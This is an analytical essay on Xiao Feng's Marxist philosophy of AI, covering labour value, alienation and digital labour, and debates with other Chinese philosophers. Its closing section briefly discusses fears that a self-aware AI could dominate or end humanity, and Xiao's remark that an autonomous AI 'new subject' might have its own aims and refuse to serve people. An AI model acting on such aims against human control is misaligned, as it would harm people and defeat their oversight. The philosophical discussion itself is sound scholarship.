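# Xiao Feng and the Chinese philosophical debate on artificial intelligence

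## Xiao Feng's argument that the harms of AI come from its capitalist use

Xiao Feng (肖峰, born 1956) is a Chinese Marxist philosopher of information and technology who explains artificial intelligence (AI) through Karl Marx's account of machines. Xiao sees AI as a continuation of the history of machines, taking over mental work as earlier machines took over physical work. The harms people expect from AI, above all unemployment, come in Xiao's view from private owners using it for profit. Xiao made this argument in two papers in *Studies on Marxism*. *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* (2019) draws lessons for AI from Marx's discussion of machinery in *Capital*. *从机器悖论到智能悖论* (2021), "From the machine paradox to the intelligence paradox", describes how AI under capitalism brings about the opposite of what it makes possible.

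Xiao signed the 2019 paper from the School of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University and from China Youth University of Political Studies. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject* (2022) and *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事* (2024), which is about whether large AI models understand anything, list Shanghai University's School of Marxism. *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* (2024), which applies Marx's theory of labour to such models, lists the School of Marxism at South China University of Technology. State projects funded both papers on capitalism. The 2019 paper was funded by projects on the philosophy of AI and on epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and the 2021 paper by a project on brain-computer interfaces.

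Schools of Marxism teach the compulsory courses in political theory at Chinese universities. Their staff also do research, and some trained in the philosophy of science. Wu Guolin of South China University of Technology has a first degree in physics, and the university's staff page for Wu (2026) lists Wu's research fields as including quantum hermeneutics and the basic principles of Marxism. Philosophy departments also work on AI. Jiang Yi and Li Zhenxin of Shanxi University ask in *多维转换* what methods philosophers need to study AI. The two groups overlap. Fudan University names Xu Yingjin, of its School of Philosophy, as chief expert of a national project with the same title as the epistemology project that funded Xiao.

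Three other philosophers help to place Xiao in the debate. Sun Weiping is a Marxist who works mainly on the theory of value and AI's effects on human life. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for a political theory built on the old idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the same academy, was an expert adviser on a Fudan report about the risks of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

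### Marx's terms

Xiao's argument relies on Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value comes from the socially necessary human labour it contains. In this theory, only living labour, the work people are doing now, creates new value. Objectified labour, or dead labour, is past work embodied in a product or tool, and it can only pass on the value it already has.

In Marx's theory, a loom that took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after 10,000 metres of cloth passes a tenth of an hour of value to each metre. The yarn passes on some more, and the weaver adds the rest. If the weaver works eight hours, and the day's wage buys goods that took four hours to make, the owner keeps the value produced in the other four. Marx called this surplus value, and the owner's taking of it exploitation. Marxists extend the scheme to software. Wen (2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, treats the data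 in a large AI model as the objectified accumulation of people's earlier digital work.

Marx used the phrase "capitalist application" for the use of machines to increase private profit, as distinct from the machines themselves. He argued in *Capital* that machines in themselves shorten labour time and lighten work, but that their capitalist application lengthens the working day and makes work more intense. Alienation is the condition in which people's own work or products confront them as a hostile power. For example, workers built the loom, but in the mill it sets the weaver's pace and threatens the weaver's job.

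### The machine analogy of 2019

Xiao starts from Marx's definition of labour power as the sum of the physical and mental capacities that a person uses in production. Machines extended the physical capacities. Xiao calls this "artificial physical ability" (人工体能), a coinage that differs by one character from the Chinese for artificial intelligence (人工智能). The steam engine made up for the weakness of muscle, and the computer makes up for people's slowness and mistakes in long, dull calculations.

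Xiao finds the same likeness in how machines and AI work. A system of machines breaks a craftsman's complex movement into simple ones, assigns each to a separate tool, repeats them at high speed and combines the results. Programmers likewise break a problem into steps and finally into operations on zeros and ones, and an algorithm then processes information in a fixed order, much as an assembly line processes goods. Since a single machine does a single job, Xiao infers that a single AI system does too, and so cannot surpass people as a whole, though many systems joined together may come closer. This inference fitted the Go programs and image classifiers of 2019 but fits current AI badly. Xiao's own 2024 paper lists translation, summaries, program code, pictures and video among the things one kind of model can produce. The argument about capitalism doesn't depend on the inference, because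 it concerns who owns AI and for what purpose.

Xiao thinks that people now feel about AI as workers once felt about steam-driven machinery. Those workers felt inferior to the machines, had to match their rhythm, and saw their own skill pass into them. People today have watched Deep Blue win at chess (in 1997, though Xiao's paper gives 1977), Watson win a quiz contest in 2011 and AlphaGo win at Go in 2016. They also have to adapt to ticket gates and online shops that reject any input in the wrong form. AI devalues mental work as machines devalued manual work. Xiao finds the precedent reassuring because people learned that machines were under human control, blamed accidents on bad management, and did not go back to handicraft.

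This is weak reassurance, because a fear can resemble an earlier one and still be justified. Handloom weavers, for example, were right to fear for their livelihoods. Xiao in effect concedes the point by going on to discuss the damage that machinery did to workers and what caused it. Xiao follows Marx, who wrote of the machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century that workers had to learn to distinguish machinery from its capitalist use, and to direct their attacks at the social form in which owners used it. In a footnote, Xiao cites Mao Zedong's *On Practice*, which describes machine-breaking as an early stage at which workers saw only the surface of capitalism. Xiao concludes that people who oppose AI as such repeat the machine-breakers' mistake.

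This is a close reading of Marx, but Marx's texts could also support a different one. In his manuscripts Marx wrote that machinery becomes, by its own purpose, a form of capital hostile to labour. Xiao quotes this remark but still blames only the social system. The difference matters because if engineers design a machine to squeeze more work out of people, it would still do so under a new owner until somebody redesigned it. Xiao approaches this point by criticising the profit motive behind AI's development as well as its use, but does not pursue it.

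The distinction between AI and its capitalist application is strongest when Xiao applies it to the "useless class", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's term for people whom AI leaves without economic value. Xiao argues that these people are useless only to capital. Employers count workers as useful when they produce surplus value, and workers replaced by AI no longer do, though they have lost none of their abilities. If society as a whole owned the wealth that AI produces, Xiao argues, the same people could study, exercise, play and create knowledge, and society could count all of this as work, making them a new useful class. Xiao takes this idea from Marx and Engels, who imagined a person hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon and writing criticism after dinner.

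Jiang Hongqun had answered Harari more combatively in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?* ("Will the proletariat become a useless class?", 2018), which Xiao lists among the references. Jiang replied that a useless class is indeed coming, and that it is the bourgeoisie. Xiao's answer is more interesting because it shows that "useless" always refers to somebody's purpose, which a reader can accept without expecting capitalism to fall. However, it does not settle how displaced workers are to live. Xiao considers ownership by a few private individuals and ownership by all of society, but not the arrangements in between, such as taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income. Xiao's conclusion follows only if those arrangements would fail.

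The 2019 paper ends its diagnosis with alienation. Xiao writes that machines under capitalism took away freedom of bodily movement and that AI takes away freedom of thought, turning a visible alienation into an invisible one. The examples are state surveillance, shopping recommendations, theft of personal data, media that confine people to what they already believe, and, in future, implants that read or control minds. Xiao lists them without describing a case. The general thesis is common in Chinese schools of Marxism. For example, Yuan (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, also traces the benefits and risks of AI to the mode of production in which people use it.

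### Five social paradoxes

Xiao's 2021 paper uses "social paradox" to mean a process in which a cause has the opposite of the result it ought to have. Marx described such a process in 1856, when he observed that machinery could shorten labour and make it more fruitful, yet left labourers starved and overworked. Xiao calls this the machine paradox. Under capitalism, Xiao argues, AI also produces the opposite of the benefits it makes possible. Xiao calls this the intelligence paradox, which combines the machine paradox with a second one concerning information.

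Most of the quotations in the paper come from Marx and Engels and describe nineteenth-century factories. They are good evidence for what Marx thought but not for claims about AI. Xiao needs present-day facts to support those, and the paper supplies them unevenly.

Xiao's argument is fairly strong when applied to information. Unlike coal, information isn't used up, and it gains social value as more people use it, so it ought to be shared. But a firm that sells information has to keep others from using it freely. Too few people would produce information without a legal monopoly, yet the monopoly leaves much of it unused. Non-Marxist economists say much the same about patents and copyright. Xiao adds that AI makes the problem more serious, because the public creates the data AI runs on but a few platforms own it.

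Xiao's example is Aaron Swartz, the American programmer who downloaded about 4.8 million articles from an academic database, faced thirteen felony charges, and killed himself in January 2013 at the age of 26. It is the only case Xiao documents in the paper with a name, dates and numbers. It is an imperfect fit because a non-profit organisation ran the database, and because Xiao says that Swartz put the articles online for everyone, whereas prosecutors charged him only with intending to.

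Xiao's paradox of intelligence and dullness is that AI is expected to make people cleverer but, under capitalism, does so only for the few who control data and algorithms. Xiao argues that workers who lose their jobs also lose the place where they exercised their minds, while those who keep their jobs only press buttons. The argument relies on the principle that abilities decay without use, and Xiao cites no study of people whose skills declined. Xiao returned to this worry in *生成式大模型与知识异化探析* (2024), arguing that large models may cause "knowledge alienation" by disabling the person who knows, distorting what that person knows, and stripping the knowledge of its value.

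In the paradox of lighter and heavier labour, Xiao argues that AI both reduces people's work and adds to it. AI raises productivity and replaces some human work, so it should shorten the working day. But it also needs data, which people produce whenever they search, click, watch, chat, shop or play online. Xiao adopts the media theorist Christian Fuchs's term digital labour for online activity that produces data from which platform owners profit, whether or not the activity is paid. Counting this activity as labour blurs the border between work and leisure. Someone who spends the night playing a game is resting from a job but also working for a platform. The time that AI saves at the office is then spent on digital labour in the evening, and Xiao concludes that smart machines have become a new means of adding to people's load.

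Whether the load has grown depends on the definition of digital labour. Imagine an office worker who used to work nine hours and read a newspaper for one. AI cuts the job to eight hours, and three hours on a phone replace the newspaper. By the ordinary count, labour has fallen from nine hours to eight. Xiao also counts the phone use as labour, which brings the total to eleven. Phone use also differs from work in Marx's factory, where hunger and the overseer kept people at the machine. Xiao acknowledges this difference by writing that digital labourers extend their hours under compulsion or "autonomously", with the last word in quotation marks.

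The definition does not matter for another group Xiao discusses, the workers whom firms employ to label training data and screen content. Xiao says they work longer hours than ever before. This factual claim about wage labour would be the best support for the paradox if it were true, but the paper provides no figures for hours, names no firm and refers to no survey. It cites Marx's remark that the most developed machinery forces workers to labour longer than "savages" did.

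Xiao argues that AI could make everyone rich, but that private ownership directs most of the gains to a few technology companies, while the majority get a small share and fall further behind. Because this claim is about relative wealth, rising wages would not refute it, but a stable or narrowing gap between rich and poor would. Xiao calls the polarisation of the most developed capitalist countries strong evidence, but cites no figures for it and nothing that would separate the effect of AI from that of taxes, trade or property prices.

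The last paradox is between liberation and enslavement. Automation should turn workers from parts of the production line into its supervisors. Xiao instead sees headbands that monitor attention, barcodes that trace each worker's defects, smart gates that check attendance, and phones and sensors that follow people home. Readers could easily look for these devices in real workplaces, but Xiao doesn't name any workplace that uses them. Xiao also counts compulsive phone use as enslavement, which stretches the word, because dependence on a phone is very different from dependence on an employer who can dismiss workers.

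### How exploitation spreads

Xiao attributes the paradoxes to an expansion in what capital can own. In Marx's time, only factory owners could afford the engines that harnessed natural forces on a large scale. Owners of AI have also gained control of the scientific work stored in algorithms, and then of the data that users produce. Each addition gives them access to more living labour, and Xiao traces this expansion in three directions.

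Xiao argues that exploitation now extends beyond the factory and the working day. The internet becomes a factory without walls, where people with no employer produce data at all hours. Exploitation also extends along the chain of production to researchers, designers and maintenance staff who may never see the production line. Xiao uses this second point to address a puzzle in Marx's theory. If only living labour creates value, a factory without workers should yield no surplus value, yet highly automated firms make large profits. Xiao replies that such a factory lacks workers only at the point of direct production. In Xiao's account, more people than before work on the "extension of the production line", and their surplus labour is now the main source of surplus value. This explanation keeps the theory consistent, but Xiao does not test it, for instance by comparing the profits of automated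 firms with the amount of research labour they employ.

Xiao argues that platforms make exploitation feel agreeable. A platform offers something useful or tempting for free, and users gladly supply data because they feel they are satisfying their own needs. Xiao draws here on the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who argues that modern capitalism uses people's own dreams and plans to drive its acceleration. Xiao also gives the harsher example of food-delivery platforms, which measure each rider's speed, pool the results and raise the standard, so that the harder all the riders work, the more the platform demands of each. This account is specific enough to check against a platform's records, but Xiao offers neither records nor interviews. Riders in China also work under such systems, which is a problem for an argument that blames capitalism alone.

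Exploitation also becomes harder to see. Profits seem to come from clever technology, but Xiao argues that they come from the labour that went into it. A smartphone looks like a means of production, yet its buyer owns only the shell, because companies keep the chip designs, the operating system and the computing power that makes data valuable. Workers in Marx's factory could at least get away from the production line at night, whereas the digital line, Xiao writes, runs inside people's heads for as long as they are awake. Even workers who lose their jobs to AI only seem to escape, because they also lose their social standing.

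The distinction between owning a device and controlling what makes it profitable is useful and holds whatever one thinks of Marx. The rest of the argument is hard to test, because it is difficult to think of an observation about workers that would count against it. Xiao treats discontent as a sign of exploitation and contentment as a sign of deeper exploitation. Having a job counts as servitude, and losing it counts as something worse. Near the end of the paper, Xiao says outright that under capitalism a person is either a tool or not even that.

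### The remedy

The 2019 paper concludes that ethical limits on AI are not enough because the trouble lies in the social system, and that people would have to own smart devices and data in common and end the private monopoly on data. The 2021 paper calls changing the capitalist system the only way out and describes two stages, socialism and communism. It argues that under socialism people need not fear that AI will replace them at work, since the wealth it creates belongs to the public, and that communism requires AI to replace them, because only then do people have the free time to develop all their abilities. Neither paper explains how a society would move from private to common ownership of AI, or who would then decide what the machines should do.

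Xiao returned to the subject with Du Qiaoling in *人工智能关联的共产主义趋向探析* ("An inquiry into the communist tendency associated with AI", 2022), published in the social science journal of South China University of Technology. In the 2019 and 2021 papers, communism is the condition under which AI would do good. The 2022 title suggests a stronger idea by linking AI with a tendency towards communism. The earlier papers contain two possible grounds for this idea. AI can produce enough wealth and free time for the life Marx described, and it works best with shared data, which private ownership obstructs.

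Other Chinese Marxists go further. Wang Ke (2021), in *人工智能在实现"两个必然"中的作用及启示*, connects AI with the claim in the *Communist Manifesto* that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat are equally inevitable. Wang argues that the changes AI is driving in production should develop into a "creative destruction" that overturns capitalist relations of production, meaning the forms of ownership and control under which people work. This line of thought risks relying on technology to bring about change that requires political action. Gong (2025), in *西方左翼对共产主义的数智化重构及其迷思破除*, criticizes Western writers who expect a "fully automated luxury communism" for this reliance on technology, and also for giving up on the proletariat. Xiao's papers of 2019 and 2021 do not rely on technology in this way, since they argue that AI left to capital only makes matters worse. They are more open to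 the criticism about the proletariat. Xiao quotes Marx on the workers who must become masters of the machines, but the workers in Xiao's account of the present are contented users, exhausted riders and the unemployed, and Xiao does not say how they would take control.

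## Marxist disagreements over AI, labour and human nature

In the argument about capitalism, Xiao treats AI as a machine like earlier ones, so firms' profits from it must still come from people's work. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, make this assumption harder to defend because they write, translate and program in response to ordinary requests. Chinese Marxists disagree about whether such systems create value, whether they diminish people or extend their powers, and what would count as freeing people from labour.

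### Does AI create value?

In the 2024 paper on Marx's theory of labour and large models, Xiao classes a model as objectified labour in two senses. It is a product that contains the past work of engineers, data labellers, trainers and the workers who made its chips. It is also a tool that goes back into production and helps other people write or calculate. Xiao compares the model to a midwife because talking to it can help users bring out new ideas of their own.

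Xiao calls a large model the present form of the general intellect, Marx's term for a society's accumulated knowledge once it becomes a force of production. Engineers in Marx's time built this knowledge into machinery, while developers now train models on text from the internet. In Xiao's account, a person who writes with a model has millions of experts behind them and is no longer a solitary author.

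Up to this point Xiao is applying Marx's categories. Xiao then proposes four revisions to the idea of objectified labour:

- Past labour now reaches people mainly as a service and less as a product. Users pay for answers and never see the hardware.
- It takes digital form more than physical form, so the same model can run on many devices and is easy to copy.
- It is no longer simply static. Training fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, but Xiao says that the model also learns from new data and improves itself.
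- The line between it and living labour becomes blurred. What a model writes depends on the user's question and wording, so it is hard to say who contributed what. Xiao writes that a model's flexible replies go beyond dead labour and look more like the activity of "digital life", or "silicon-based labour".

The move to digital services does little to weaken Marx's theory, since Marx used a schoolmaster as an example of a worker who produces surplus value. The revision about self-improvement is partly mistaken, because the chat models of 2024 did not change their parameters while answering questions; developers collected data and retrained them. Xiao partly concedes this at the end of the paper, where the model's "self-evolution" depends on people using it. The blurred line is a more serious problem, because the labour theory of value depends on a sharp one, and Xiao draws one early in the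 same paper.

*人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (Wang Shuixing, 2021) examines AI through the labour theory of value and distinguishes sharply between human labour, which creates value, and AI, which only passes on its own value until it becomes obsolete. Wang begins with a January 2020 ruling by a Shenzhen court that an article generated by software of the technology company Tencent was a work under copyright law. A Shanghai company had to pay Tencent 1,500 yuan. Wang replies that the ruling protects the program's owner but does not show that the program creates value, because people supply its purpose and data, and engineers maintain it.

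Some of Wang Shuixing's other arguments are weaker. One is that AI buys nothing, so if it replaced all workers, nobody could buy what it made. Wang Shuixing infers from firms' continued adoption of AI that human labour must still be the source of value, but their continued adoption shows only that they still have customers. Wang Shuixing also says that accepting the complete replacement of human labour would mean denying the labour theory of value, and with it the foundation of classical Marxism. That explains why the question matters to Marxists, but it isn't evidence for either answer.

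Suppose a consultant needs 10 hours to write a report without AI, so the report is worth 10 hours of labour. With a model, the consultant needs one hour. If building and running the model takes 5 million hours of labour, and it helps to write 10 million reports before it becomes obsolete, it adds half an hour to the value of each report. Once everybody works this way, a report is worth 1.5 hours, of which only the consultant's hour is new value. In a ten-hour day, the consultant now writes ten reports instead of one but still creates ten hours of new value. Wang Shuixing makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the same labour creates the same value in the same time with or without AI, and that only the quantity of useful things changes.

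If the model's own activity counts as living labour, and it did the nine hours of work that the consultant no longer does, the report is worth 10 hours again, as it was before automation. The half-hour spent on the model becomes something like its wage, and the owner gets 8.5 hours of surplus value from a machine. Marx's charge that profit is unpaid human work would then be false for most of the profit. But if the model's work is measured by its running time, say two minutes, the report is worth barely more than one hour, and the model has produced less value than it cost. Marx's theory gives no way to choose between these measures, because its unit is an hour of a person's work at average skill, and Xiao does not propose another unit.

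Whether Xiao's blurred line threatens the labour theory of value depends on what Xiao means by it. If Xiao means only that nobody can tell which sentences came from the consultant and which from the model, the theory is safe, because nobody could divide a piece of cloth between the weaver and the loom either, and Marx simply counted the weaver's hours. The theory is in trouble if Xiao means that the model itself performs living labour. The paper contains passages that support each reading, but it concludes that a model nobody uses is a "dead thing" and quotes Marx's statement that only living labour can preserve or increase objectified labour. The harmless reading also fits Xiao's earlier work better. In the 2021 paper, Xiao warned against crediting profits to technology, because this easily supplies "grounds" for rejecting the theory. "Silicon-based labour" is probably best taken as a figure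 of speech, though an unfortunate one for a defender of the theory. Wen also describes large models as objectified labour, but avoids the problem by explicitly distinguishing objectified from living labour.

The digital form of models creates another difficulty, which Xiao does not pursue. For Marx, a thing's value depends on the labour needed to produce it now, not on the labour it originally took. Xiao quotes Marx's observation that reproducing a scientific result takes far less time than the original work did, and uses it to explain why models save their users so much time. But the observation also applies to the model itself. If copying a model takes almost no labour, most of the half-hour that it passes on should disappear, and whatever the owner charges beyond the running costs comes from exclusive control. In *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, on the limits of labour's liberation in the age of AI,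 Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) describe such income as a "digital ground rent" that firms collect through patents and enclosed data. This seems a better description of the income from a model than the value of the labour stored in it.

Liu and Li also offer a clearer version of Xiao's blurred line. They hold that AI is no longer simply dead labour, because it can pass on its value without a worker to operate it, but that it still creates no surplus value. If the consultant's last remaining hour of work were no longer needed, the report in the example would be worth half an hour of labour, all of it transferred from past labour. This departs from Marx, who held that past labour needs living labour to activate it, but it keeps the claim most important to a theory of exploitation, that machines create no surplus value.

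Defenders of Marx have to explain how a factory without workers still makes a profit. Yu Tianyu (2025), in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思*, presents the opponents' case well. They argue that either the profit arises when the goods are sold, which breaks Marx's assumption that goods exchange at their values, or the AI creates it. Yu's main reply uses Marx's distinction between concrete labour, the particular activity that makes a useful thing, and abstract labour, the expenditure of human effort in general, which forms value. Yu argues that when AI takes over a task, people's concrete labour changes from doing the task to developing and directing the AI, and abstract labour continues. This reply gets weaker as models take over more of the development and direction, and Yu says only that it holds "at least at the present stage".

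Yu therefore considers an AI that needs no people even for its own development. Yu argues that an automated firm can profit from surplus value produced elsewhere, as long as people work somewhere in the economy. The mechanism comes from the third volume of *Capital*. In a hypothetical economy, a bakery and an automated mill have each invested 100. The bakery's workers produce 40 of surplus value and the mill produces none. Investors move from milling to baking, which raises the price of flour and lowers the price of bread until each firm earns about 20. Xiao attributed the profits of automated factories to the labour of researchers and maintenance staff, whereas Yu's explanation does not require the automated firm to employ anyone.

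Yu thinks capitalism would collapse if nobody worked anywhere. AI could replace people as producers but not as consumers, so capital would be selling to itself, with no outside source of growth. Commodity value would end along with capitalism, and the labour theory of value would have completed its historical task. This is a better defence of the theory than Wang Shuixing's, because it does not require machines to depend on people for ever. It also makes the theory almost impossible to refute by pointing to automation, since on Yu's account people create all the value as long as they work, and no value is left to explain once they stop.

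### Alienation or confirmation of human powers

AI may change what people are even if it creates no value. Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, argues that AI is still immature but is developing into an alien force outside the people who made it. Because all of society now relies on intelligent technology, the technology dominates people, openly or covertly, and they become the "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving social system. The "digital poor" gradually lose the chance to work, and with it the value work gave their lives. The global economy then has no place for them, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd". Robots also blur the boundary between people and machines, which makes "What is man?" a practical question.

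Xiao blames alienation on the owners of AI, whereas the abstract of Sun's paper emphasises the technical system itself and does not mention capital. Taking AI away from its private owners would remove the cause Xiao identifies, but it would not obviously help people who have become vassals of a system that no longer needs their work.

Wang Shuixing (2022) answers Sun in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"*, whose title calls AI a "new confirmation" of human nature as Marx understood it. Wang Shuixing lists the Chinese version of Sun's article, published in 2020, among "doomsday" ideas such as the useless class and the end of humanity, and adds that blindly following Western academic talk shows a lack of confidence. Marx located human nature in human beings themselves, in labour, and in the whole of their social relations, and Wang Shuixing argues that AI enriches all three. Implants and gene editing may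 give people new abilities, machines take over dull and heavy work, and a smartphone connects its owner with the whole world. Wang Shuixing calls the new alienation that Sun describes an interlude in the forward march of history.

In Marx, alienation and confirmation can occur together, though Wang Shuixing presents them as alternatives. Wang Shuixing and Xiao both quote the passage from the 1844 manuscripts in which Marx calls industry an open book of man's essential powers. Marx adds there that these powers have so far appeared in the form of alienation. A cotton mill shows what human beings can do, and it also wears out the people who work in it. Similarly, AI may confirm the powers of humanity, or of its engineers, while a translator who has lost a livelihood to it experiences only the loss. Wang Shuixing accepts most of this, arguing that AI under capitalism negates the worker and concluding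 that AI both alienates and enriches people but on the whole enriches them. The remaining disagreement with Sun is over how much weight each effect deserves. Wang Shuixing says there are too many examples of enrichment to list, but does not try to weigh them against the losses.

Xiao has taken both sides. The 2021 paper describes alienation spreading from production into all of life. *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (Xiao, 2022) uses Sun's term "new alienation" for four kinds of digital work: selling one's feelings on platforms, driving oneself to overwork, working for free while consuming, and working under total surveillance. Xiao again blames the capitalist application of the technology. The 2024 paper, by contrast, calls the large model a mirror of human abilities and a confirmation of people's essential powers.

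These positions are consistent in principle, because the 2024 paper is about what a model is made of and the earlier papers are about who owns it. Marx distinguished alienation from objectification, which happens whenever people put their abilities into a product, whoever then owns it. But the 2024 paper concludes that people are moving towards a new liberation as they work with models. That conclusion needs an account of who owns the models, which the paper does not give.

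Xiao therefore describes the same activity in opposite ways. When someone spends an evening correcting a chatbot's answers and the company uses the corrections for training, the 2024 paper implies that this person is helping to build a tool that gets better the more people use it. The 2021 paper implies that they are an unpaid digital labourer whose data a platform has taken. Both can be true, but a Marxist reader will want to know why the 2024 paper leaves out the unpaid labour.

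A second tension concerns whether writing with a model sharpens or dulls the writer, a factual question about skill that public ownership of every model would not settle. In 2021 Xiao argued that workers who only press buttons lose their other mental abilities, but in 2024 Xiao praised a tool that produces documents at one click for strengthening its user. Xiao's other 2024 paper, on "knowledge alienation", takes the pessimistic side, so Xiao had not simply become more hopeful.

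Despite their differences, Sun, Wang Shuixing and Xiao look forward to much the same future, in which people and intelligent machines evolve together. Sun wants an "ecological system" of this kind, Wang Shuixing writes of the common evolution of artificial and human intelligence, and Xiao's 2024 paper ends with people and machines evolving in cooperation. Sun's position is less gloomy than Wang Shuixing's list of doomsday ideas suggests, because Sun treats alienation as a danger on the way to that future.

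### Less work or better work

When Marx and Engels wrote about the future of labour, they sometimes described liberating or even abolishing it, and sometimes called it life's first need. Wang Tian'en (2024), a philosopher at Shanghai University, tries to reconcile the two descriptions in *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开*. Wang Tian'en argues that the labour to be abolished is repetitive toil, which drains work of meaning in factories and at keyboards alike, while the labour people need is free, creative activity with information, or "information work". As AI takes over the repetitive toil, people move to information work, a shift Wang Tian'en describes as the natural result of information technology.

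This attractive reading of Marx assumes that machines will take the dull work and leave the interesting work to people. Yet large models write stories and make pictures, while the people who label their training data do some of the most repetitive work there is. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, argue that AI has extended automation from the production of wealth to the production of meaning, and that this breeds a "transparent nihilism". If they are right, the information work Wang Tian'en describes can also be automated. Wang Tian'en could reply that people still play chess even though computers beat them, so a machine's skill need not spoil an activity for those who love it. This reply holds only for people who do not have to earn their living from the activity.

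Liu and Li are more doubtful that technology will bring liberation by itself. They argue that firms did not develop AI to free anyone and, following Marx, that capital adopts a machine only when it lets workers spend more of their time working for capital. In the earlier example of the consultant, AI saves nine hours on each report, and those hours could become free time or nine more reports. Under capitalism, the employer decides which. AI therefore supplies only what Liu and Li call the technical preparation for liberation.

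Liu and Li distinguish four ways in which AI enters labour. The people who develop it lose control of the data and algorithms to platforms. Those who work with its help lose their independent judgement and become appendages of the machine. Others lose their jobs to it, and everyone who uses it performs digital labour outside working hours. The second claim directly contradicts Wang Tian'en. If AI shortens a consultant's work on a report, for example, the consultant could spend the remaining time deciding what the report should argue or checking the machine's sentences for errors. Wang expects the former and Liu and Li mostly expect the latter, although they also write that AI requires better-educated workers, who learn and grow on the job. Both views could be right about different occupations, but neither paper examines a particular one.

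Liu and Li see open-source software as one source of resistance inside capitalism. When developers share code and models, the general intellect starts to become a "collective intellect" that no single owner controls. They compare this with the cooperative factories in which, according to Marx, workers became their own capitalists. Their example is DeepSeek, which published core parts of its technology in 2025, but it fits the comparison poorly because it is a private company whose management chose to publish. Liu and Li concede that large firms, with their advantage in data, computing power and markets, can absorb what others share. They conclude that society has to take algorithms and data into common ownership, and they point to China's state-led programme for sending data from eastern China to computing centres in the country's west. Public control of such infrastructure may well limit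 private monopoly, but it does not show that anyone in China works shorter hours or has more say over their work, which is what Liu and Li mean by liberation.

Xiao's papers contain both ideas of liberation. In 2021, Xiao wrote that AI would take over people's toil. In 2024, Xiao wrote that people become freer by working with AI, and no longer said that they should work less.

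## Xiao, Zhao Tingyang and Duan Weiwen on machines that surpass people

Marxist hopes for liberation through AI assume that people will stay in charge of their machines, but other Chinese philosophers ask whether they will. In *人工智能的心智及其限度* (The Mind of AI and Its Limits), Qin Zizhong describes two public fears. One is that AI will make the world severely unequal without ever becoming self-aware, and the other is that it will become self-aware and dominate or even end humanity. Qin links the first to everyday experience and empirical research, and the second mainly to science fiction and philosophical argument.

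Xiao's work on capitalism deals with inequality. In the 2019 paper on Marx and machines, Xiao advises readers to criticise capital's motives for developing AI instead of asking whether the technology itself might turn against people. This advice is safe only if people can control the machines, whoever owns them. Xiao supports the advice with a technical argument that AI will not surpass people as a whole.

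### From specialised machines to a "new subject"

Xiao inferred that each AI system must be specialised because AI, like machinery, splits work into simple operations. People can coordinate all their abilities and adapt to the unexpected, so Xiao thinks the fear that AI will overtake them has no scientific basis. Xiao makes one exception for combinations of systems with different functions, whose intelligence could become increasingly comprehensive.

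The argument wrongly infers that a machine is specialised because its operations are simple. Unlike a loom's movements, which are useful only for weaving, a computer's operations on zeros and ones are useful for any task that someone can program, so breaking work into them makes the computer general. The AI systems of 2019 were specialised because engineers had trained each one for a single job. Developers now train one network on text of every kind, and it can translate, program and answer questions. Xiao noted in 2024 that such models learn patterns from data without experts writing the rules. If so, nobody has to divide the mental work into steps beforehand, which the 2019 argument assumed was necessary.

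The performance of later models also counts against Xiao's conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the longest time horizon at about one hour, and newer models have gone well beyond that. Someone who works on a software problem for hours has to plan, find mistakes and change course, which is the adaptability that Xiao reserved for people. The results show that breaking work into simple operations has not confined AI to simple jobs. They don't show that AI surpasses people in everything, least of all in manual skill, because the tasks are largely software problems with checkable answers. Xiao could reply that today's AI agents are integrated systems, because they join a model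 to search engines and other programs. But then the exception would cover much of the AI that people now use, leaving little of the reassurance.

Xiao relied less on technical limits in the 2022 paper on the cognitive subject, meaning the one who knows rather than the instrument used for knowing. Philosophers had agreed that only human beings could be cognitive subjects. Xiao holds that present AI lacks human cognitive ability, so the question that matters now is how to divide mental work between people and machines. Xiao wants values to govern that division, starting from the principle that human beings are the purpose of technology. Xiao argues that people will then always be able to remain the only cognitive subjects.

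This conclusion rests on a factual claim, that people can remain the subject, and a moral claim, that they should. The moral claim could still hold if the factual one stopped being true. In a hospital, for example, a program might read scans while a doctor decides what to look for and what to believe. If the program became better at those decisions too, the doctor could no longer claim the role on grounds of ability. The hospital might still keep the doctor in charge on principle, but it would then make worse decisions and perhaps miss tumours.

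By 2024, Xiao had given up much of the 2019 position, which held that people can understand machines but machines cannot understand people. Xiao now describes large models as a possible route to general AI, cites researchers who see an early version of it in existing models, and expects models that keep learning to become agents with some autonomy. Xiao argues that such a model could count as a "new subject" that performs living labour, or at least as part of a "mixed subject" of person and machine. Xiao's other 2024 paper, on the dispute over whether models understand, proposes a broader idea of understanding that combines humanist and functionalist views and ends in cooperation between people and machines.

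Xiao does not work out what this concession means for the argument about capitalism. In 2019, Xiao expected that AI would become humanity's servant once society stopped developing it for profit, and that people would voluntarily guard against its risks. This is plausible if AI is a tool, but a new subject might have aims of its own, and common ownership would not make it accept being a servant.

### Zhao Tingyang on self-aware machines

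Zhao thinks a self-aware machine would be a mortal danger to humanity, which is an unusual view in China. Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that AI has caused less panic there than in the West, partly because many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. Song adds that the *Book of Changes*, a classic that both Confucianism and Daoism draw on, taught people to treat change as normal. Zhao takes from the same book the idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the continuation and flourishing of life, and treats it as a limit on change. Zhao argues that the ancients invented farming, clothing and writing to secure their future, so an invention that could end human life defeats the purpose of inventing.

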